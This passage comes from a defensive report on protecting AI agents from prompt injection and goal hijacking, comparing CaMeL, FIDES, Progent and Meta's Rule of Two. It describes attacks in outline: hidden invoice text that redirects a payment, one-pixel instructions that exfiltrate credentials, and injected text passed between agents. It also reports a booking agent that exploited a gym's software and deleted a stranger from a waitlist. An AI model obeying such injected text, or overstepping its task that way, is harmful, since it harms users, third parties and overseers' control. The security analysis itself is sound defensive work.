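| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% succeed | Over 95% succeed |
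| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% succeed | 96% succeed |
| Four injection classifiers | Score incoming text | Not given here | Over 90% succeed against three, 71% against PIGuard |

The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had ample computing power and, against the classifiers, received the confidence score after every attempt. A real attacker would seldom see that score. Nasr and colleagues defend these conditions by arguing that security should not depend on an attacker's ignorance or small budget. They also warn against using the rates to rank the defences, because the tests differ too much. The result suggests that none of the 12 defences is sufficient on its own. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

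They found one reason for optimism in older research on image recognition, where training made models meaningfully robust only if the attacks evolved during training. Guo and colleagues later used this kind of training, which may help explain why its gains also held against human attackers.

### Results for 2026 models

Models have become much harder to hijack since those tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The attacker could refine its attacks and had 200 attempts at each coding or computer-use scenario and ten at each browser scenario. The figures below are for the models with extended reasoning on.

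| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use through the screen | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

In the first two rows, the safeguards are classifiers that inspect tool results. In the browser row, they also include a check on outgoing actions, so the zero cannot be attributed to input filtering alone. A zero in 129 scenarios also does not prove that the rate is zero. If 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

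Resistance to attack also depends on the setting. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, succeeded in only 0.45 per cent of coding attempts but 29.7 per cent of browser attempts without safeguards. A buyer should therefore ask for results in the setting where the agent will work, though these are not always available. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one kind of connection.

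A benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan compares models from different developers, using 1,130 attacks that people devised in a public contest and that worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 per cent against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacks were not designed for these models, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more often.

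Later releases have held these gains. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Cheaper models are also catching up. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers but did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a computer through the screen.

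CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse did not hold.

### Why a small failure rate adds up

Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of injections, so that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is

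1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The chance rises to 95 per cent with 300 attempts, which an attacker can send by email at almost no cost.

Real attempts are not fully independent, so the total success rate climbs more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38 per cent success after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. The gap arises because attacks nearly always fail on some tasks and repeatedly succeed on others.

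A low average success rate can understate the risk to a particular company. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.54 per cent, but all the successes came from a single scenario, where the rate was about 7.5 per cent. A company's agent tends to do the same job every day. If that job resembles the weak scenario, the company faces the higher rate, and an attacker who makes ten attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

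Attackers also benefit from scale, because one malicious web page can reach every agent that opens it. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.2 per cent of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. At that rate, a malicious page that 10,000 agents read would hijack about 20 of them.

Filters are still worth having, partly because failed attempts are visible. An organisation that blocks a sender after the first flagged email reduces the number of attempts, *n*, which can help as much as a better classifier. It must also assume that some injections will succeed and limit their effects.

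### The hidden line in the invoice

The most useful control for the accounts-payable agent, and one of the simplest, is to have the harness extract the supplier's name, invoice number, purchase order, amount and due date, check the format of each, and pass only those fields to the model. The hidden line then never enters the model's context. The agent doesn't need an account number from the invoice because it pays to the account on file.

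Comparing the visible page with the extracted text would also expose white type on a white background, and the harness could then hold the invoice for a clerk. That comparison would miss the same sentence in black type, but extracting only fixed fields would exclude the sentence whatever its color.

This has a drawback, because suppliers do sometimes change banks and put real information in the body of an invoice. Any invoice with text outside the expected fields could go to a clerk, who would confirm a change of account by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

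Memory needs a matching rule: the agent may record that it paid an invoice, but no document should be able to write bank details into its memory. If an earlier version of the agent had read the whole invoice and saved a note that the supplier had changed banks, that note could redirect next month's payment even if next month's invoice were clean. If each existing note were stored with its source, staff could find and remove everything the agent learned from that invoice.

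## How are an agent's goal and plan kept intact?

Filters and training let some malicious text through, so developers also need ways to protect an agent's goal after it has read that text. The most reliable designs settle the plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. These designs offer much less protection when an agent loses its goal without being attacked.

### Hijacking, drift and specification gaming

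In goal hijacking, an attacker makes the agent serve the attacker's purpose instead of the user's. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which change the tools an agent calls or their order, from attacks on data flow, which corrupt a value passed through those calls without changing their sequence. For example, a false account number on an invoice can redirect a payment even if the invoice contains no instructions and the agent takes exactly the steps the user wanted.

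Goal drift can happen without an attacker, when a series of small changes over a long task moves an agent away from what the user asked. An agent reconciling a year of invoices might start by matching each one to a purchase order and end by checking only the totals, perhaps because the harness shortened the conversation and dropped the original instruction. There is little evidence on this kind of drift. Baek and colleagues found that the security studies they examined concentrate on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, and give less attention to threats that develop over long tasks.

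Specification gaming means meeting the wording of a request in a way the user would reject. In August 2026, an Australian case drew attention to it. Andrew, an employee of an AI company, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to book a place in a popular morning gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list, which Andrew had not requested.

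Demir (2026), in *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi*, adds that this customer was ahead of Andrew on the list and that the agent could not restore the entry. The agent's stated reason for the removal was to test its abilities. If so, the removal fits the definition less well than the early booking, because testing its abilities was not part of the task. But a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and a shorter waiting list would also have served the request.

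GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) connects the case to the Australian Signals Directorate's warning about agents that find loopholes. The agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad authority, and have a person review what they do. Tracking untrusted text would probably not have helped here, because Andrew's request was trustworthy. He just didn't mention the gym's rules or its other customers.

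### Plans that outsiders cannot change

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats as an open research question whether anyone can build a model that provably keeps instructions separate from data with practical overhead. Plan-first designs do not depend on the answer, because they let the model confuse the two only where the confusion cannot add an action.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the principle behind these designs: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the simplest version, called plan-then-execute, the agent lists its tool calls before reading any untrusted input. For example, if asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send one email to a fixed address. A malicious calendar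 entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's content.

A stricter version splits the work between a privileged model, which plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts something, such as a date, ordinary software stores it under a name that the privileged model can refer to without seeing the content.

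Simon Willison, who proposed this design in 2023, describes its main weakness in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return their own address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there even though its plan is correct.

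### CaMeL

Google DeepMind built CaMeL to close this gap, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Willison and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. The trusted planner, a privileged model, receives the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
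2. The isolated reader, a quarantined model, extracts information from free text when the program calls for it. It has no tools and must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and keeps the results in variables.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values carries their history with it.
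5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. The function allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder. The program fetches the email, has the reader extract an address, and sends the reminder there. Since the address came from an email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A policy can then allow the reminder to go to an address the user already trusts and require the program to ask the user before sending it to any other.

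The planner has to write code for results it has not seen, so developers must document the exact format of each tool's output in advance. They usually need to do this only once. The reader's work is easier than the planner's, so a smaller model can do it, possibly on the user's own machine. If it runs there, the company that hosts the planner never receives the user's emails.

### FIDES and its labels

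In CaMeL the planner finishes before any tool runs, which doesn't work for tasks where the right steps depend on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual loop of planning and acting but restricts what the agent may do after reading untrusted data.

Every piece of data in FIDES has a label with two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality part can be a simple choice between public and secret, or the set of people who may read the data. If a value *z* depends on *x* and *y*, its label *ℓ* is the join of theirs:

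*ℓ*(*z*) = *ℓ*(*x*) ⊔ *ℓ*(*y*)

For labels made up of an integrity level *i* and a set of readers *R*, the join is

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

where T ⊔ T = T and any combination that includes U is U. So one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. If the clerk, the manager and the auditor may read a ledger entry, and the manager, the auditor and the supplier may read a contract, only the manager and the auditor may read a summary of both.

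FIDES checks two kinds of policy before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it arose in a trusted context. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Developers can also require trusted values for particular arguments, for example for a message's recipient but not its body.

A model's output takes the joined label of everything in its prompt, because there is no sure way to tell which parts influenced it. In an ordinary agent, one email from a stranger would therefore make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, much as CaMeL does. The planner can pass a variable to a tool, have an isolated model answer a question about it, or open it, but opening it makes the conversation untrusted.

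The isolated model can also be restricted to answers too short to contain an instruction. For example, if the planner needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, the model can be allowed to answer only yes or no. An attacker can still make the answer wrong but cannot fit a command into it, so a policy may reasonably let the planner act on the answer.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. *AgentDojo* (2024) began with 97 tasks. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. Against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. With them off, 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted variables and then continuing.

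That zero depends on how the researchers counted. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks on the full system, which the researchers reclassified after inspecting them. Across all the planners they tested, they did not count blocked calls, actions the policy allowed, or attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions as successes. Altered text could still matter a good deal to anyone who relies on it.

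The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted data recovered part of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel tasks, where the policies already allowed most of the necessary tools and GPT-4o struggled with variables. Using o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68 per cent. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to prevent.

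*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents running newer models than GPT-4o and o1, using only the fixed plan and no data policies. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners seem to cope better with having to plan without seeing the data.

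The same study ran 949 attacks per model on a version of AgentDojo for teams. CaMeL reduced the average success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Nearly all of that reduction came from older models such as GPT-4.1, for which the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. Without CaMeL, 1.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. On these figures alone, CaMeL has large drawbacks and little benefit for a company using a current model. But the benchmark's attacks were not designed for these models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking GPT-5.5's zero as evidence of general resistance. The argument for a fixed plan is that its protection does not depend on the attacker's skill.

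Stricter rules reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, also writes the whole plan first, then checks every flow of data through it before any tool runs. On AgentDojo, turning these checks on reduced attack success to zero and the share of tasks completed from 53 to 29 per cent. Most of the loss came from legitimate plans that passed outside data to an important action.

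Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is. In practice, companies make an ordinary agent ask permission before each consequential action, and benchmarks don't count those interruptions. Using the model o3-mini, they counted the AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking permission. An ordinary agent finished 24.3 per cent and FIDES 50.1 per cent. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1 per cent by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. The objection is fair for companies that require approval each time, but for a company that lets its agent act freely, the protection does reduce the number of tasks completed.

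PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The risk is that someone who endorses a document after looking at the visible page also endorses any text hidden in it.

### What the guarantees cover

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add a tool call to the program, but the data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program pays an invoice when the reader answers "approved" and forwards it to a clerk otherwise, the author of the invoice may be able to choose the outcome. Planners should therefore not write branches in which an outsider's answer releases something valuable.

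The guarantee also assumes that the software tracks labels correctly, which is easy to get wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) addresses this with a small programming language for agents and a machine-checked proof that untrusted data cannot influence values labelled as trusted in programs written in that language. The proof covers the working interpreter that calls the model, so developers do not have to trust that a separate implementation matches the theory. It does not cover what someone could infer from whether a program finishes.

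Labels can also disappear between systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent handled the database text as untrusted, but then included it in its message instructing the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. When the researchers made the agents send instructions and data through separate channels and kept the labels attached, no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

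Even a perfect interpreter enforces only the policies someone has written. Willison, who has found access rules hard after two decades in application security, worries about asking ordinary users to write and maintain these policies. The labels need the same care. The FIDES test marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This was a reasonable way to test enforcement, but a company has to label its data without knowing which attacks it will face.

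Several kinds of failure lie outside the guarantees altogether:

- The planner can misunderstand the request. Kolluri and colleagues point out that tracking data flows does not prevent such mistakes, so it can replace human approval as a defence against attacks but not as a check on the model's competence.
- The trusted inputs can be malicious. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is safe, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that an attacker might get a user to paste in a harmful prompt. A tool's description can also mislead the planner. SPA has an optional mode that hides the descriptions, but it often fails to match the plan to the installed tools.
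- The reader can return false information in the right format. FIDES can stop an email from triggering a payment, but if the agent is summarising the user's messages, one of them can still cause the summary to come out empty.
- Secrets can leak indirectly. If a program repeats a harmless web request once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can see the requests can count them. FIDES restricts direct flows of data and accepts some leaks of this kind, because blocking them all would rule out too many useful tasks.

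### Softer controls

Many agents cannot work from a fixed plan, and a fixed plan can be wrong, so developers also use controls that make a bad plan less likely or easier to notice.

Explicit prohibitions are the easiest control to add. Andrew could have told the agent to use only the normal booking page, to leave other people's bookings alone, and to report back if the class was full. Such a list helps with specification gaming by supplying limits that the request left out. But in a prompt it is only a request to the model, and it covers only what its author thought of. Few people would think to forbid a gym assistant from deleting a stranger's booking.

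Bounded control flow constrains a plan without fixing every step. A developer can cap the number of steps, prevent an agent from creating new tasks for itself, or make it choose its tools before it reads any data. Costa and colleagues tested the last measure on the same AgentDojo attacks, and it reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20, one fewer than FIDES allowed with its policies off. It cannot stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs, such as a false payment by an agent that makes payments.

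Step limits also help against drift, since an agent that must stop after 50 steps has less time to move away from its goal. A harness can also repeat the original request word for word at fixed points and each time the history is shortened. This seems sensible, but it needs testing on long tasks. A plan written as a complete program resists drift better, because the interpreter follows the same lines however long the task takes.

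Plan review checks the steps before the agent takes them. A person can do this for important tasks, but software can also do part of it. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, turns the planner's program into a map of every path it could take and checks the map against rules before any tool runs. One of its rules reads

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "at every point on every path". Under this rule, wherever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may derive from untrusted data. Other rules can require an action, such as resolving or escalating every open security incident before the agent finishes. These rules help against drift because they catch a plan that omits a required step.

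When a plan fails, CaMeLoT describes the offending path to the planner, which can try again. SPA instead ends the task, so that nobody can keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. CaMeLoT's approach completes more work and seems safe from injection, since no outside text has entered at that stage. However, retrying could let the planner satisfy a rule's wording but miss its purpose, so someone should review plans that pass only after several attempts.

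The remaining control gives a second model the user's request and each proposed action, and the model judges whether the action serves the request. Task Shield, a published defence, takes a similar approach. This check can catch actions that labels miss. For example, deleting another customer serves no obvious purpose in a gym booking, so a second model might well have flagged it.

Task Shield's protection is only probabilistic because its judge is a language model, which can make mistakes. If the judge's input includes text that an attacker has influenced, the attacker can try to manipulate the judge too, as many times as the system allows. Most requests also leave much unstated, so the judge has to infer what the user would accept, and even careful people might disagree about that. Kolluri and colleagues therefore class Task Shield as a heuristic defence, which offers no guarantee. Comparing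 labels gives the same result every time but doesn't take purpose into account. An agent with serious powers needs both methods, and the model's approval should never override a failed policy check.

### The account number on the invoice

Suppose that the accounts-payable agent uses a fixed plan, and that its planner has written this program for an invoice from a supplier called Harlow Paper:

```
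invoice = open_invoice("4417")
details = ask_reader("Find the amount and account number", invoice)
pay("Harlow Paper", details.amount, details.account)
```

The hidden line is an instruction to update the supplier's record before paying. The agent cannot carry it out, because the program was complete before the interpreter opened the invoice and has no step that edits records. But the same line contains the attacker's account number, and the reader may well return that number as the answer. If it does, the payment step the clerk wanted sends the money to the attacker. The tested version of FIDES might not have stopped this payment, because its policies covered how the agent had decided to make a call but not the call's arguments.

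A policy that requires a trusted account number would stop the payment. CaMeLoT's rule would stop every payment made this way, including legitimate ones, because the amount also comes from the invoice. A better program takes the account from the supplier's record and the amount from the purchase order, and uses the invoice only to check that the amounts match. If they do not match, it sends the invoice to a clerk.

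The invoice now influences a single yes-or-no decision. CaMeL's fixed plan allows this, and a FIDES policy could accept it because the answer carries so little information. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA would reject even this program, because it treats any action that depends on an untrusted comparison as untrusted.

When a supplier really has changed banks, the clerk who confirms it should approve only the new account number, not the whole invoice. Once the number is in the supplier's record, the system will label it as trusted. If the attacker had already changed the record, by any means, the false number would also be labeled as trusted, and the payment would pass every check described here.

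## How are tool calls limited and contained?

A fixed plan is not always possible or correct, so each tool call needs its own checks. These can be more exact than checks on free-form text because a call has a name and a set of arguments.

### One call from proposal to effect

Suppose the accounts-payable agent proposes to pay Harlow Paper £1,240 for invoice 4417. In a well-protected system, the call passes through up to seven stages:

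1. The schema check compares the call with the tool's declared format. It rejects an unknown tool, a missing account number or an amount in words, but a fraudulent account number in the right format passes.
2. A policy enforcement point outside the model decides whether the agent may use the payment tool at all for this task.
3. Argument limits apply to the details, such as the payee, the account and the largest permitted sum.
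4. A person approves the call if its risk justifies the interruption.
5. The harness runs the tool in a sandbox, where it can reach only the files and programs it needs.
6. Outbound limits restrict the network addresses the tool can contact, in this case to the bank's payment service.
7. If the payment turns out to be wrong, a rollback procedure cancels it or tries to recover the money.

All the checks have to apply to the call that actually runs. A policy check offers no protection if the model can revise the payment afterwards, so the harness should lock the arguments at the start and repeat every check if any argument changes. Indirect references need the same care, because a call to pay "the account on file" can pass the checks and still send money to a different account if someone edits the record before the call runs.

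Some limits also have to apply to the total over time. A cap of £5,000 per payment does little if the agent can make a hundred payments. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss Limits* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents trade on users' accounts at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The platform has no built-in limit on losses. It relies on users to set limits on a subaccount, which can contain a run of bad trades but protect only the users who set them.

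### Progent, a policy language for tool calls

Engineers could write these limits into each tool separately, but a common language makes them easier to review. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, propose one in which a policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. An invented policy for the Harlow Paper payment, in slightly simplified notation, might read:

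```
forbid pay when { not (amount <= 5000) },
    fallback request user inspection

allow pay when { supplier == "Harlow Paper"
                 and account == "20458811"
                 and amount <= 1240 }
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first, so any payment above £5,000 goes to the user for a decision. A payment of £1,240 to the account on file matches the second rule and goes through. The same payment to the account number in the invoice's hidden line matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it, as it does every call that no rule allows. It also blocks edits to the supplier's record, because the policy has no rule for that tool. The agent normally receives an error message explaining the refusal and can continue the rest of its task.

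The conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, so this policy would let the agent pay the invoice twice. The payment service still needs its own check for duplicates.

Progent has a language model write a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, because writing one by hand for every request would take too long. That first policy may be too narrow. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the agent has to read the email to learn that it must post a message on Slack. But an attacker can also use an email to ask for new permissions.

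Progent therefore lets the model propose changes and uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to classify them. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The solver looks for a call that *P*′ would allow and *P* would block. If one exists, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise, the change can only remove permissions. Replacing Harlow Paper's account number with another counts as an expansion, even though it doesn't make the policy longer, because it would allow a payment that the old policy blocked. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can shrink between approvals but cannot grow.

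They tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, both as the agent and as the author of the policies. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, and far fewer attacks succeeded:

| Treatment of policy changes | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Progent accepts every change | 1.0% |
| Progent refuses every expansion | Slightly under 1.0% |
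| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Progent also lowered the AgentDojo rate for Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent. All these models are now old, so the improvement on a current one would probably be smaller in absolute terms.

Shi and colleagues obtained the headline figure of 1.0 per cent with Progent accepting every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore played no part in the result. The figure shows that a language model can write fairly good policies, even when attackers try to manipulate it into loosening them. Three kinds of attack designed to do this raised the success rate only marginally.

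*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile tool results may cause a policy update to relax the rules, and because hand-written policies are prone to error. The solver addresses the first problem only if someone reviews the policy expansions and rejects the bad ones. It does not address the second, because it compares the new policy with the old one and cannot verify that the old one was correct.

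Progent also cannot stop an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer one permitted product over another, or one who only corrupts the agent's written answer. It does not yet work for agents that click on a screen, where the arguments to a tool call are screen positions rather than names or amounts.

A policy enforcement point is useful only if actions cannot bypass it. Progent can run as a proxy between a finished agent product and its external tools without changes to the product, but calls to the agent's built-in tools do not pass through the proxy. Developers can cover those calls too by adding Progent to the agent's own code. The payment service is a better place than either to enforce a payment limit, because it also receives requests from people and programs that do not use the agent.

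### Why combinations matter more than single permissions

Permissions that look reasonable individually can be dangerous together, but nobody can review every combination. Even 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so reviewers need a simpler test.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The untrusted content carries an attacker's instructions to send out the private data, and EchoLeak involved all three capabilities.

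Willison describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding environment. Researchers at PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page made to look like an integration guide. Google's Gemini model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then used a browser subagent to send them to a malicious site.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this observation into a design rule and widens it. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

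- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Property C includes changes of state, so the rule covers fraudulent payments and deleted databases as well as leaks. Meta presents the rule as an interim measure until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

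A harness can enforce the rule during a session. Let *S* be the properties the session has used so far, and *p*(*c*) the properties that the next call *c* would use. The call runs without approval only if

|*S* ∪ *p*(*c*)| ≤ 2

When the accounts-payable agent opens a supplier's invoice, *S* becomes {A}. When it looks up the supplier's bank details, *S* becomes {A, B}. A payment would add C, so the harness requires a clerk's approval first. The agent can still do all its reading and preparation unattended.

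This counter must not reset too easily. A session that loads a stored note about an untrusted page, or receives another agent's summary of that page, has property A even if it opens no outside document.

The rule would have stopped EchoLeak and the Antigravity attack, since both needed all three properties. Its protection is weaker than it first appears, though. The diagram of the rule in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) marks every overlap of two properties as "Safe", which is too generous:

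- An agent with A and B can give its user a false summary. It may also have an outside channel that nobody counted, such as a chat window that loads images from any address.
- An agent with A and C but no private data can still publish an attacker's text on a company's website.
- An agent with B and C faces no injection, but it can delete the wrong records by mistake.

Meta claims only that its rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and the rule does that reasonably well. Mistakes and specification gaming need other controls.

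The rule also excludes many of the agents that people most want. Meta's example, Email-Bot, reads new messages from anyone, searches the user's inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. A support agent that reads complaints, looks up accounts and issues refunds also has all three, as does a coding agent that reads web pages, can access private source code and publishes changes. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents anytime soon?*, argues that people do not yet appreciate how much this restricts the use of agents.

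Developers can often narrow a property instead of giving up the product. Email-Bot could write drafts for the user to send. The accounts-payable agent could have a payment tool that pays only approved invoices, in full, to accounts on file. That tool still changes state, so it counts the same under the rule as a tool that can pay anyone, but an attacker gains much less from hijacking it. The rule is therefore better as a first screen for agents that need closer design work than as the final decision on deployment.

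### When should a person approve a call?

Meta's exception for supervised agents depends heavily on the supervisor. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that the exception shifts the burden to users, who in the vendor's experience do not handle it well.

One reason is fatigue. Suppose a clerk gets 200 approval requests each working day and one request in 50,000 is fraudulent. On average, the clerk would approve honest requests for about a year before the first fraudulent one arrived, and by then approval would be a habit. Extra training would not help much, because every request the clerk had seen would have been fine.

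Developers have begun to make agents ask users for permission less often. According to Willison, in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Auto mode replaces many permission requests with automatic decisions. Users can then focus on the requests that remain, but the automatic controls have to be good enough to work on their own.

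The person approving a tool call also has to see exactly what will run. If the model writes the approval request, it might read "Pay Harlow Paper for invoice 4417", which is accurate but leaves out the new account number. An attacker who controls the model may also control that sentence. The harness should build the request from the call itself, show the payee, sum and account in full, and highlight anything that differs from the record. Any explanation from the model should be labeled and shown separately.

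Commands are harder to display for approval than payments. A request to "run the tests" may start a script that an attacker has just edited, so a familiar command can have a new effect. The reviewer needs to see which files have changed since the last approval, and a sandbox should limit what the script can do in case the reviewer misses something.

The best reply to fatigue is to ask according to risk and reversibility. For the accounts-payable agent, this could work as follows:

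| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | Run without asking: tag an invoice | Run within a daily total: pay a small approved invoice to an account on file |
| **Serious harm** | Run after automatic checks, with notice and a delay: schedule a large payment for the evening | Ask first, with full details: change a supplier's bank account |

Fixed software must assign each call to a cell, because a hijacked model would describe its own actions as harmless. The daily total matters because an attacker who knows that payments under £500 need no approval can request twenty payments of £499.

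Progent also reduces the number of questions, by having a person approve new permissions instead of individual calls. Only 6 per cent of the policy changes in the AgentDojo tests expanded permissions. But each approval then covers every call that the new rule allows, so a mistake does more harm. The perfect result with human review assumed a reviewer who never gave unrestricted access to the payment tool and rejected every malicious address. It shows what ideal supervision could achieve, and a less attentive reviewer would do worse.

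### Sandboxes, outbound limits and rollback

A sandbox limits the harm a tool can do, whether by accident or under an attacker's control. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes the one available in OpenClaw, the agent that booked the gym class. OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, an isolated environment that shares the host computer's operating system, but users have to switch this on. According to its documentation, the container is "not a perfect security boundary" but materially limits access to files and processes.

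The other approach, a program called nono, gives the agent a list of permitted resources at startup, which the operating system's kernel enforces. It also keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. The model cannot override these limits, whatever it has read. The program is meant for developers' own machines, not for agents that run remotely for long periods.

A virtual machine isolates code more strongly than a container because it has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not immediately expose the host. It uses more memory and takes longer to start, but the stronger isolation is usually worth it for code from an unknown source, as long as nobody copies passwords or shares work folders into the machine.

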